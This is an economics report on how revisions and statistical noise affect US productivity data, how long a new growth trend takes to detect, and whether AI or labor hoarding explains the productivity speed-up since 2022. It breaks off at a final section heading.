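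### How large revisions usually are

Glaser and colleagues followed 64 quarters, from 2000 to 2015, from their first estimate to the one five years later:

| | First estimate | Third estimate | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average labor productivity growth (percent, annualized) | 2.18 | 2.31 | 1.86 |
| Average size of change since the first estimate (points) | – | 0.86 | 1.64 |

The first estimates explain only 46 percent of the variation in the five-year figures, and the third estimates explain 60 percent. Estimates for the first quarter of the year are the least reliable. The direction of the early revisions doesn't help predict the later ones, so an upward revision in the first few months is no reason to expect more.

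Averaging over many quarters doesn't remove all the error. Average growth for the whole 16 years ended up 0.32 points lower than first estimated, a gap almost half the size of the 0.7-point speed-up Syverson uses as his example. Glaser and colleagues trace many of the large downward revisions to the period around the Great Recession.

The average revision of −0.32 points over 64 quarters doesn't show that future revisions will lower growth. Revisions to single quarters vary so much that this average could be due to chance (its standard error is about 0.27 points if the quarters are independent). Recent revisions have tended to raise growth. BLS put average productivity growth since late 2019 at 1.8 percent before the 2025 government shutdown and at 2.2 percent by March 2026. Roughly half of the increase came from revisions to old quarters, and the rest came from adding two new ones.

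Year-on-year growth is more reliable than annualized quarterly growth. Between the first and third estimates, 80 percent of the revisions to year-on-year productivity growth in 2000–19 fell between −0.5 and +0.4 percentage points. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised annualized growth for the second quarter of 2025 from 3.3 to 4.1 percent but left year-on-year growth at 1.5 percent, because it had also lowered growth in earlier quarters.

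Even a full year's figure can change a lot in a narrower series. The same release cut 2024 productivity growth in nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, from 4.3 to 2.6 percent. The revised rate is ordinary, but the original was faster than nonfarm business productivity grew in any five-year stretch since 1948.

### One quarter through its releases

BLS had planned to publish third-quarter productivity on November 6, 2025, according to its *Schedule of Releases and Revisions for Productivity Program*. The government shutdown delayed publication until January 8, 2026, when BLS reported growth of 4.9 percent, with output up 5.4 percent and hours up 0.5 percent. All three figures were unchanged in the next release, on January 29, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Up 4.9% in Q3 2025* (2026).

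The payroll benchmark then cut the number of jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). On March 5, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised third-quarter growth in hours down to 0.2 percent and productivity growth up to 5.2 percent. It left output growth at 5.4 percent.

The 400,000 missing jobs are about 0.25% of US payroll jobs. Removing them from the count lowers the year's growth in hours, and so raises productivity growth, by about 0.25 points. This change comes entirely from a better count of workers, and it is more than twice the 0.1 points a year that CBO expects AI to add to TFP growth.

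Ma also describes how Erik Brynjolfsson read the new job figures. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade, and wrote that the benefits of AI were becoming visible. Forecasters were then expecting fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7 percent. BEA's first estimate, five days after Ma's article, was 1.4 percent, and by June it was 0.5 percent. The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 was 2.2 percent on March 5 and 2.1 percent on March 24. (From the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025 it was 2.5 percent, which is closer to his estimate.)

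Brynjolfsson's estimate combined a corrected figure for jobs with an output forecast that proved much too high. Anyone who updates only one half of the productivity ratio risks the same error. Brynjolfsson did caution that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

### What observers in the 1990s could not see

People living through the computer boom saw different productivity figures from today's. Revision raised the estimate of 1999 productivity growth from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, turning a fairly good year into one well above the average for the best postwar decade.

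Until 1999, GDP did not count software that firms wrote for themselves as investment, so early figures missed part of the boom's output. Glaser and colleagues note that adding this software raised the level of GDP considerably but its growth rate only a little. They also find that revisions to the level of hours were much larger in the late 1990s than afterward, possibly because BLS had not yet switched its payroll survey to a random sample.

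In 1996, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan suspected that the official productivity figures were too low, partly because profits were strong while prices rose slowly. He had to argue from indirect evidence at the time, but later data supported him.

Revisions can also change how a boom compares with what follows. In 2013, BEA began counting research and development, and artistic works such as films and books, as investment. This raised average productivity growth from 1995 to 2011 by 0.15 percentage points a year. It hardly changed output before 2003, so nearly all of the increase must have come in the later years, at about 0.3 points a year. The revision therefore made the slowdown after the boom look milder but barely changed the boom itself. A similar change in definition could alter the baseline for judging AI's effect on growth.

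### Are the US statistics getting worse?

The 43-day shutdown in October and November 2025 delayed the third-quarter productivity release by two months, according to The Productivity Institute, so the first estimate came 14 weeks after the quarter ended instead of five. BEA published its first GDP estimate for the fourth quarter, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), on February 20 instead of January 29. By the third quarter of 2026, both releases were back to their normal lags.

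BLS never collected October 2025 data for its household survey, which normally supplies the hours of the self-employed, so that gap is permanent. Earlier that year, it had also stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities because it no longer had the resources. BEA needs price data to turn spending into real output.

Larger revisions might be one sign that the official data have become much less reliable. The table shows the four quarters whose first productivity estimates BLS has published since the shutdown and later revised. The figures for early 2026 come from Quartz (2026), Newsroom America and 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

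| Quarter | First estimate (percent) | Later estimate (percent) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 | +0.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 | +0.7 |

The average change is about 0.6 points, less than the 0.86 points that Glaser and colleagues found between first and third estimates. Four quarters are too few to prove that nothing is wrong, and the later estimates aren't all equally old. Revisions also reveal only the errors that better data later correct. If a survey loses respondents and nothing replaces their answers, the figures can become less accurate without large revisions.

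### Faster sources

Tax records can help predict benchmark revisions to payroll employment before they are published. BLS publishes a quarterly census of employment, based on employers' unemployment insurance reports, that covers about 97 percent of jobs. Baker argues in *Downward Job Revision Means Strong Productivity Upturn Under Biden* that careful observers used this census to predict the rough size of an earlier benchmark revision. The census helps predict revisions only to hours, though, and most revisions to productivity come from revisions to output.

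The quickest guide to output is a running estimate such as GDPNow, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta calculates from monthly data during the quarter. On August 26, 2026, it put third-quarter GDP growth at 4.6 percent, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate 4.6 Percent* (2026). That figure came two months before BEA's first estimate of 3.4 percent and was closer to BEA's second estimate of 4.3 percent. But forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2025 were badly wrong, and GDPNow is designed to predict BEA's estimate, so it can't be expected to correct that estimate's errors.

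Other countries have no clear advantage over the United States. Eurostat publishes its first estimate of euro area GDP about 30 days after the quarter, much like BEA, while Britain's Office for National Statistics takes about six weeks. A more serious problem for British figures on hours worked is that the office suspended estimates from its Labour Force Survey in October 2023 because too few people were responding. An error of half a percent in measured hours could create or hide the recent fall in UK hours that McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report.

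## How long does it take to tell a new trend from noise?

Even without data revisions, a new trend would be hard to see at first because productivity growth swings widely from quarter to quarter. Kahn and Rich calculated in 2006 that annualized quarterly growth in US nonfarm business had a standard deviation, or typical swing, of nearly 4 percentage points around its average of 2.3 percent. Growth was negative or above 5 percent in 43 percent of the quarters since 1947. With that much noise, a one-point rise in the trend can take more than a decade to confirm, while a ten-point rise would be clear almost immediately.

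### A simple detection time

Averaging over more quarters cancels out some of the noise. If quarters vary independently, the average of n quarters has a standard error (the typical gap between the measured average and the true trend) of

standard error = 4 ÷ √n

That is 2 points after one year, 1 point after four years and half a point after 16. A common rule is to treat a rise as real once it reaches two standard errors, which noise alone would produce only about 2 percent of the time. Setting the rise equal to two standard errors and solving for n gives

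n = (8 ÷ rise in the trend)²

| Rise in the trend (points) | Quarters needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 131 | 33 |
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 7 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 |

A speed-up half as large takes four times as long to confirm. Syverson's example of a 0.7-percentage-point speed-up would take a generation. If a 1.5-point speed-up began in 1997, it would have taken until 2004 to confirm under this rule, about when the computer boom ended.

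These times give only an even chance of detecting a real rise in the trend. If the trend has risen by one point, the measured increase after 64 quarters is as likely to fall short of two standard errors as to exceed them. An 80 percent chance of detecting the rise would take about 129 quarters, or 32 years.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the old trend is known, but economists have to estimate it from equally noisy data. An average of fifteen years of past growth has a standard error of about half a point. A one-point rise would never reach two standard errors, however long anyone waited, because new data can't make the old average more precise. Using older data doesn't solve the problem, since earlier decades had different trends.

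But productivity growth has varied less in recent quarters than the postwar average. It ran at annualized rates of 4.5 and 5.2 percent in the second and third quarters of 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *Productivity and the Fed*. St. Louis Fed president Musalem put fourth-quarter growth at 1.6 percent in a 2026 speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. The latest figures for the first three quarters of 2026 are 0.3, 2.1 and 3.6 percent. The standard deviation across these six quarters is 1.9 percentage points, and including the two weak quarters before them would raise it to about 2.3.

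We can't tell from so few quarters how volatile productivity now is, and the pandemic caused much larger swings. Still, 2.5 points is a reasonable guess for calm times. The next table shows how many quarters are needed at each level of volatility, both when the old trend is known and when it is estimated from 15 years of data.

| Rise in the trend (points) | Swings of 4 points, old trend known | Swings of 4 points, old trend estimated | Swings of 2.5 points, old trend known | Swings of 2.5 points, old trend estimated |
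|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 131 | never | 51 | 341 |
| 1 | 64 | never | 25 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 54 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two years are enough to detect a rise of three points or more in every column. A one-point rise, which is roughly the rise now in question, could take about six years to detect or never be detectable, depending on the assumptions. In September 2026, *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026) put business productivity growth at 2.5 percent a year since early 2023, compared with 1.5 percent in 2005–22. Even with the lower volatility figure of 2.5 points, a one-point rise over three and a half years is only about one and a half standard errors.

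The formula also assumes that one quarter's growth is unrelated to the next quarter's. If a fifth of each quarter's deviation from trend carried over into the next, detection would take 50% longer in every case where the old trend is known. French (2001), in *Estimating changes in trend growth of total factor productivity*, found no such carryover in quarterly TFP growth from 1959 to 1998, so this may be a minor problem.

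The business cycle is a bigger problem, and it makes the short detection times for large rises less reliable. Kahn and Rich (2011), in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, recall that productivity seemed to have grown by more than 6 percent in 2009. That was at least 4.5 points above the slow trend for a full year, which was enough to pass the test. But the jump came from cuts in hours during the recession, and slow growth followed. A large rise that begins during or just after a recession therefore has to outlast the recovery before it counts as a new trend.

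An observer also has to decide when the new period began. Starting the count at the first strong quarter inflates the average. French allowed for this by testing every possible break date and keeping the one with the strongest result. This method required a test statistic of 7.17 for 90 percent confidence, compared with 2.71 for a single date chosen in advance. The statistic grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so not knowing the date makes the wait about 2.6 times as long.

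Detection times for GDP growth should fall between those for the two levels of volatility in the table. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for a one-year average. That is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for quarterly growth, which lies between the table's two levels.

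### How a regime-switching model works

A regime-switching model can do better than a comparison of averages if, as it assumes, trend growth stays near one of a few rates for years and then jumps to another. French found that this assumption suits TFP, whose trend seems to change rarely but sharply, as it did in 1973. Methods that assume a smooth trend blur such jumps, and he found that with one common smoothing method the slowdown of the 1970s could appear four or five years late.

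The economist James Hamilton introduced these models in the late 1980s. As the San Francisco Fed's *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* explains, nobody can observe which regime the economy is in, so the model has to infer it from the growth figures. A simple version with two regimes works as follows:

1. Researchers use past data to estimate the growth rate in each regime, the size of the noise and the chance of a switch in any quarter. They don't have to choose the dates of past switches.
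2. The model starts each quarter with the previous probability of high growth, adjusted for the small chance that the regime has just changed.
3. When the new growth figure arrives, the model compares how likely that figure would be in each regime.
4. It raises or lowers the probability of high growth in proportion.

The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) estimates trend growth at 1.3 percent in the low regime and 3.0 percent in the high one. Suppose quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the initial probability of the high regime is 10 percent, and the regime does not change. A quarter of 5 percent growth is about 1.35 times as likely in the high regime, so it raises the probability only to 13 percent. If the next quarter has zero growth, the probability falls back to 11 percent.

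If growth were exactly 3 percent every quarter, the probability of a new trend would take 49 quarters to rise from 10 to 90 percent. With noise of 2.5 points, it would take 19 quarters. So even an ideal model using only productivity figures would need between five and twelve years, and detecting the change sooner would require more information.

### What wages and consumption add

Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found that productivity data alone did not provide enough evidence of the shift in the 1990s, even after they controlled for the business cycle. They therefore added data on real pay per hour and real consumer spending relative to hours worked.

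Their reason comes from the standard theory of growth. If technology improves faster, workers produce more per hour and competition among employers raises their pay at the same rate. People also spend more as they become richer. In the long run, all three series should therefore grow at the same rate. For each one, the model separates growth into four parts:

growth = average growth + shared trend + shared business cycle + noise in that series

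Productivity, pay and spending share a trend that can switch between a high and a low growth rate. Hours worked, a fourth series, help identify the business cycle. A jump in productivity that doesn't appear in pay or spending is more likely to be noise. A modest rise in all three is stronger evidence of a new trend than a large rise in one.

If all three series were equally noisy and their errors were unrelated, evidence would build up three times as fast, and the wait in the example would fall from 49 quarters to about 16. But the errors overlap. Kahn and Rich adjust output and pay with the same price index, so if that index misses quality improvements in software, both series will look too weak.

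AI could cause a more serious problem, because the theory assumes that labor's share of income is stable in the long run, so that pay keeps up with productivity. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, productivity could grow rapidly while pay stagnated. The model might then put a low probability on high growth during the kind of break many people expect from AI.

### Recognizing the boom of the 1990s

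Kahn and Rich tested their model on the data as they stood each August from 1993 onward, except in 1996, when a change in statistical methods left a gap, to see what it would have shown at the time. The probability of high growth rose distinctly with the 1998 data, and with the 1999 data it was almost the same as with full hindsight. The model dates the shift to about 1997, so it would have given a first sign within a year and a clear answer within two.

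Most economists took longer. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that about half of the acceleration was cyclical and that much of the rest was confined to the technology industry. Economists generally accepted the optimistic view only during the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing fairly well.

French's break test also failed to detect the boom. Using TFP data through 1998, he found a statistically significant break at the 1973 slowdown but no others. The test could not have detected a shift in 1995 because it requires enough data on both sides of a break, and the latest date he tested was in mid-1993. With 40 years of data, the rule he followed excludes the most recent six years as possible break dates.

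Kahn and Rich's two-year figure is probably too optimistic for AI. Productivity growth had picked up by 1996, but they found in their 2003 paper that a switch became fairly certain only with data through the end of 1999. That took about four years, and statisticians needed a few more months to publish the data. Kahn and Rich also designed their model after the boom had become obvious. They used only the numbers available at the time to test it, but they already knew that a model with two growth rates would fit the period well.

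They also tried adding share prices, which react to news much faster than productivity does. This mostly made the estimates more erratic, even in hindsight. The high share prices of AI companies are therefore poor evidence of a new productivity trend.

### The slowdown that the model missed

The next shift was a fairer test of the model because it came after Kahn and Rich had built it. In mid-2005, weak pay growth began to raise the estimated probability of low productivity growth. Statisticians then revised pay growth upward. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich put the probability of low growth below 5 percent and called the earlier warning a "false alarm". They forecast that productivity would keep growing by nearly 3 percent a year.

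The warning was right. In August 2007, the model suddenly gave a high probability that slow growth had begun in 2004. Kahn and Rich attribute the change mainly to revisions that lowered growth over the previous three years. The 2009 recovery then made the model's results uncertain again. In June 2011, its probability of low growth was only about 0.4. After another set of downward revisions, it jumped to 0.9 in August, so a lasting signal came seven years after the slowdown began.

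The Cleveland Fed paper, which Kahn and Rich wrote with a colleague, rates the model more favorably. It dates the slowdown to the beginning of 2005 and finds that the model would have detected it within two years. But this test uses only the data from each August. The August 2006 data showed a distinct decline in the probability of high growth, and the August 2007 data confirmed it. The test therefore omits the confident but mistaken reading from November 2006.

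Economists still don't quite agree about the slowdown in US productivity growth. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) cites two studies that date it to about 2006 and estimate that it lowered annual growth by only 0.4 percentage points. The difference in growth rates between Kahn and Rich's two regimes is four times as large.

### What the models show in 2026

Three Federal Reserve banks have used regime-switching models to estimate the probability that the US economy has returned to high productivity growth:

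| Bank | Series used | Latest data | Probability of high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | Productivity, pay and consumption | Third quarter of 2024 | 41 percent |
| San Francisco | Labor productivity | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 57 percent |
| San Francisco | TFP, adjusted for utilization | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 21 percent |
| St. Louis | Productivity, pay and consumption | First quarter of 2026 | 25 percent |

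The San Francisco Fed and the St. Louis Fed published their estimates two days apart in May 2026. Using labor productivity, the San Francisco Fed estimated a slightly better than even chance that a new era had begun, while the St. Louis Fed estimated a chance of about one in four.

Some of the difference comes from the methods. The San Francisco Fed runs its model separately on each productivity measure. Only labor productivity reflects capital deepening, so heavy spending on data centers can raise the probability for that measure without raising it for the other. The St. Louis staff followed Kahn and Rich's approach, which also requires pay and consumption to grow faster. Their data included one more quarter, which was weak. Musalem concluded that the probability of high growth was meaningfully below one half.

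The Cleveland estimate shows how sensitive these models are to revisions. It was below 5 percent until new and revised data came out in late 2024, according to the Cleveland Fed. The revision raised average productivity growth since 2019 by only 0.21 percentage points a year, but it raised consumption growth by 0.28 points and pay growth by 0.35. A move in the same direction by all three series counts as strong evidence in the model, even if a single data update caused it.

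The San Francisco Fed also compared the present with the 1990s by rerunning its model on data ending in 1997. Both probabilities were rising by then, and labor productivity gave the stronger signal, but neither made it certain that a boom had begun. The economists see the same pattern today and call it a reason for cautious optimism. They note that the model used revised data, so people in 1997 would have been even less sure.

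The comparison shows that a mixed reading is compatible with the early stages of a boom. It is weak evidence that a boom is under way, because it looks only at a case in which one followed. The Cleveland Fed points to upticks in the mid-1980s and early 1990s that did not lead to booms, and to false signals around the recession of 2007–09. During the pandemic, its model also showed a burst of high growth that soon faded. There have been too few booms to tell how often readings similar to 57 percent are followed by one.

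A two-regime model is also limited because its high regime is growth of about 3 percent a year, and it has no category for unprecedented growth. If growth reached 8 percent, the estimated probability of being in the high regime would eventually be near 100 percent. These models are therefore useful for detecting the smallest kind of break but can't do much to distinguish it from a larger one.

### Stanford's tracker for explosive growth

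Economists at Stanford have built a tool for the largest kind of break. The Transformation Tracker, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes, follows 12 US indicators that should change if AI were about to cause explosive growth. Three come from Nordhaus's tests, and the others include interest rates and energy use. For each indicator, the lab simulates what could have happened without a change:

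1. It fits a straight trend line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how long deviations from the line tend to last.
2. It uses these results to generate artificial histories, and fits a new trend line to each one. The spread between these lines shows how uncertain the original line is.
3. It simulates the years after 2019 many times, with the same kind of noise but with the trend held flat at its 2010 level.
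4. It compares the actual average over the past year with the simulated ones.

A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild. Readings at or below the 20th percentile count as contradictory evidence, and the rest are neutral. These were the ratings on July 1, 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence |
|---|---|
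| GDP growth | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral |
| Highest capital share along any industry's supply chain | Neutral |
| Computing and related equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
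| Software and research as a share of all business assets | Strong |
| Energy consumption | Neutral |
| Electricity generation | Mild |

The supply-chain measures track the share of spending on a product that becomes income for owners of capital, including those of its suppliers and their suppliers. At 100 percent, machines would be making the product and all its inputs without paid human work. Real interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates.

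The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had listed one fewer mild rating two months earlier. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation on either date.

The two strong ratings don't show that anything changed when AI arrived. The lab holds the trend flat from 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually move above the simulated range. The lab chose this deliberately because it considers the persistence of such trends to be evidence. It says both strong indicators are continuing a historical upward trend. Their rise is consistent with a slow approach to an automated economy.

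The neutral rating for labor productivity is also easy to misread. Quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so a one-year average has a standard error of 1.25 points. Growth would therefore have to be about 1 point above the center of the simulated range to count as mild evidence, and about 2 points above it to count as strong evidence. (Including uncertainty in the trend line would widen the range.) A speed-up of 0.7 points could last for decades and usually be rated neutral. That is acceptable in a tracker for explosive growth, but it means a neutral rating is not evidence against a smaller break from trend.

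### False alarms when many series are watched

Some of the tracker's ratings could be due to chance. If nothing had changed and the 12 indicators were independent, two or three of them would reach the 80th percentile on average. There would be a 46 percent chance of at least one strong rating and a 12 percent chance of at least two.

In July 2026, six of the 12 indicators were at or above the 80th percentile. If the indicators were independent, at least six would reach that level by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But they are not independent. For example, two measure software's share of other assets, and three measure capital's share of income in different ways. If the 12 series behaved like four independent ones, at least half would reach the 80th percentile about 18 percent of the time.

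Repeated checking raises the risk of a false alarm. The lab updates the tracker every month, but its one-year averages overlap, so it gets only about one independent reading a year. Over ten years, an indicator whose underlying trend never changed would still have about a 40 percent chance of at least one strong rating. With 12 independent indicators, at least one false alarm in a decade would be almost certain.

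False alarms matter more because real breaks are rare. By Kahn and Rich's dating, the United States has spent about 45 years in the low-growth regime since 1973, with one confirmed shift to high growth. A yearly test with a 5 percent error rate would have produced about two false alarms over those 45 years. Even if it had also detected the real shift, most of its alarms would have been false.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 12 independent indicators at about 5 percent, each would need a threshold of roughly 2.6 standard errors instead of the 1.6 that corresponds to the 95th percentile. That would require about two and a half times as many quarters of data. Kahn and Rich's approach avoids some of the need for extra data by using a few series that should in theory move together. However, analysts have to choose the series before they see the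 data, because with enough industries and indicators to pick from, someone who looks for a break afterward will nearly always find one.

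## What do the US figures since 2022 show?

US labor productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. If the faster pace is real, an hour of work now produces about 3 percent more than it would have at the 2010s rate. AI probably explains only a small part of that gain. The speed-up began before firms used much generative AI, and productivity growth hasn't risen further as they have used more. There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026, though, so AI's contribution could now be rising.

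### Steady output, very few extra hours

The table shows growth in the business sector, including farms, in percent, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September 2026 release.

| Period | Output | Hours | Labor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The newest productivity release, from November 5, covers the third quarter of 2026. At annualized rates, nonfarm business output grew 3.7 percent and hours 0.1 percent, so productivity grew 3.6 percent, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the year, productivity grew 2.1 percent.

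The December update will include the upward revision of GDP growth to 4.3 percent, which could raise the year-on-year rate to about 2.4 percent. The strong quarter looks genuine because gross domestic income grew by 4.4 percent. BEA calculates that measure from what people and firms earn rather than what they spend. Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI buildout.

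Year-on-year productivity growth stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent from mid-2025 to mid-2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's data series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (FRED, 2026). Annualized quarterly growth ranged from 0.8 to 5.2 percent over the same period. Hours changed little, so almost all of this variation came from output. Haver Analytics' *Productivity* (2026) also attributes the weak productivity growth between late 2025 and mid-2026 to slow output growth.

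Hours have grown slowly partly because few new workers are available. Barr (2026), a Federal Reserve governor, said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that job creation and labor force growth were both near zero in 2025. Hiring was still weak in November 2026, when payrolls fell by 6,000 and forecasters had expected a gain of 85,000 (Yardeni, 2026, *Economic Week Ahead*).

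Manufacturing is about a tenth of the economy and contributes little to the speed-up. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes a revival there similar to the one in business as a whole. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.5 percent a year since late 2019, up from 0.1 percent in the previous business cycle.

### The speed-up depends on the dates

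Economists quote different figures for the same speed-up because they choose different start dates and baselines. All rates in the table are in percent per year.

| Source | Recent period | Recent rate | Earlier period | Earlier rate | Speed-up (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 | 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Syverson | Since mid-2022 | 2.2 | 2010s | 1.5 | 0.7 |
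| Li | Since early 2023 | 2.5 | 2005–22 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Luck | Since 2022 | 2.4 | 2013–19 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Brynjolfsson | 2025 | 2.7 | Past decade | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The highest estimate covers a single year and relied on an output forecast that proved too high. Measuring from early 2023 also makes growth look stronger, because the period then starts with the first strong quarters. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* reports productivity growth of 2.7 percent a year from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025.

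The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids this problem by measuring from the last peak of the business cycle. Its figure also changes with revisions. In March 2026, BLS raised it from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, partly because it revised hours worked down.

A speed-up of 0.7 points could still be noise. Even if the standard deviation of quarterly growth has fallen to 2.5 points, average growth over 17 quarters has a standard error of 0.6 points. That uncertainty is why estimates of the chance of a high-growth era from Federal Reserve models range from 21 to 57 percent in 2026.

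### Does TFP confirm it?

US labor productivity growth in 2025 was 0.8 percentage points higher than the 2005–18 average. In the official figures, TFP contributed about 0.4 points of the difference, capital deepening 0.2 and workforce skills 0.1. TFP contributed more in 2024, when it grew unusually fast.

Labor productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but TFP adjusted for how hard firms use their workers and machines grew by 0.07 percent. These figures come from *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a July 2026 analysis by the economist Philip Luck for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Luck concludes that almost nothing is left of the productivity boom after the adjustment.

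That comparison overstates the role of utilization, because labor productivity growth also reflects capital deepening and workforce skills. Together these contributed 1.3 points in 2025. If they contributed as much in the year to early 2026, utilization explains about 1.1 points of the 2.4-point gap.

A single year of adjusted TFP is also weak evidence. If its quarterly swings are as large as those of labor productivity, a one-year average has a standard error of at least 1.25 percentage points, so a reading near zero is compatible with underlying growth of 1 percent or more. Such a reading is still some evidence that AI had not produced a large, visible rise in efficiency by then.

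### Brynjolfsson's case for AI

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the US was moving from a phase of investment in AI to a "harvest phase" in which the investment pays off. As Ma summarizes his argument, US output kept growing at a healthy pace in 2025 while employers added very few jobs, so output per worker must have jumped, as the J-curve predicts. He also describes a small group of "power users" who have AI agents carry out whole workflows and finish in hours what used to take weeks.

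Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, found supporting evidence in information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 even though employment fell. He accepted that earlier job cuts probably corrected overhiring during the pandemic. But because the cuts had continued while the industry boomed, he concluded that AI was making a large contribution.

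AI may well have raised productivity in that industry, but the industry is too small to explain the national figures. If it produces 5 percent of business output, its productivity growth would have to rise by 14 percentage points to add 0.7 points to the total. The evidence about power users has the same problem. Brynjolfsson himself says that many businesses still use AI minimally, as one would expect if the aggregate effect were small.

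The later data have also weakened the case that a harvest of AI's productivity gains began in 2025. Productivity grew by about 2.2 percent that year, less than in 2024, and by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The slowdown since 2024 is well within the normal noise, so it doesn't show that AI's effect is shrinking. But the data no longer show the acceleration that Brynjolfsson's argument was meant to explain.

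### Luck's case for hoarded workers

Luck thinks most of the speed-up comes from firms working off surplus staff. In his account, firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and they have let the surplus shrink since 2022. This raises output per hour without any contribution from technology, and the gains stop when the surplus is gone.

CSIS supports this with three kinds of evidence, the simplest of which is national growth accounting. Output has grown about as fast as in 2013–19, but annual growth in labor input has slowed by 1.3 percentage points. Capital input has also grown more slowly, which Luck finds hard to reconcile with a boom in technology that replaces workers.

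Luck compares the present with past episodes. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its normal 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity rose because firms cut hours faster than output fell. He thinks today's pattern looks like 2009. He rejects a comparison with the early years of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995, because hours were rising then.

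The most important evidence comes from comparing industries. Luck tests whether industries more exposed to AI had a sharper slowdown in hours growth after 2022, or a larger pickup in productivity growth through 2024. None of his six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, predicts either outcome. A measure of how many surplus workers an industry kept through 2021 does predict where hours growth then slowed. When he includes both surplus labor and AI exposure in the same regression, only surplus labor predicts the slowdown.

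### How well does the hoarding explanation hold up?

The national accounting can't separate the two explanations. If AI let firms produce the same output with fewer people, output would also stay on trend while hours grew more slowly. Luck acknowledges this and relies on the slowdown in capital to rule out the AI explanation, but monthly software subscriptions don't count as capital.

The comparison with the 1990s is also inconclusive. The labor force was growing then but barely grew in 2025, so a technology boom today would raise output less and show up more as slow growth in hours worked. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show hours flat in 2024 and rising slightly since, although Luck writes that they are falling.

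A shortage of workers can raise labor productivity without any surplus to work off, because each remaining worker has more equipment. If hours grew 1.3 points more slowly and capital grew as before, capital deepening would add about 0.5 points a year to labor productivity growth (0.4 × 1.3). Capital has also grown more slowly, so the actual effect is smaller.

The level of productivity is also hard to explain by hoarding. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year both since late 2019 and since mid-2022, so it must have averaged roughly 2.2 percent between those dates too. That puts productivity in mid-2022 nearly 2 percent above its old path of 1.5 percent growth a year. If firms had many surplus staff at that point, productivity should have been below the old path, so either the surplus was small or something else had already raised productivity. By the third quarter of 2026, productivity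 was nearly 5 percent above the old path, and working off a surplus could not have raised it that far without earlier gains from another source.

The industry comparison is the strongest part of Luck's case, but errors in the data could distort it. If the data overstate an industry's hours in 2021, the industry will seem to have hoarded workers that year and shed them afterward, even if it did neither. His published result also links hoarding to slower growth in hours, not directly to faster productivity growth.

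### Can both be right?

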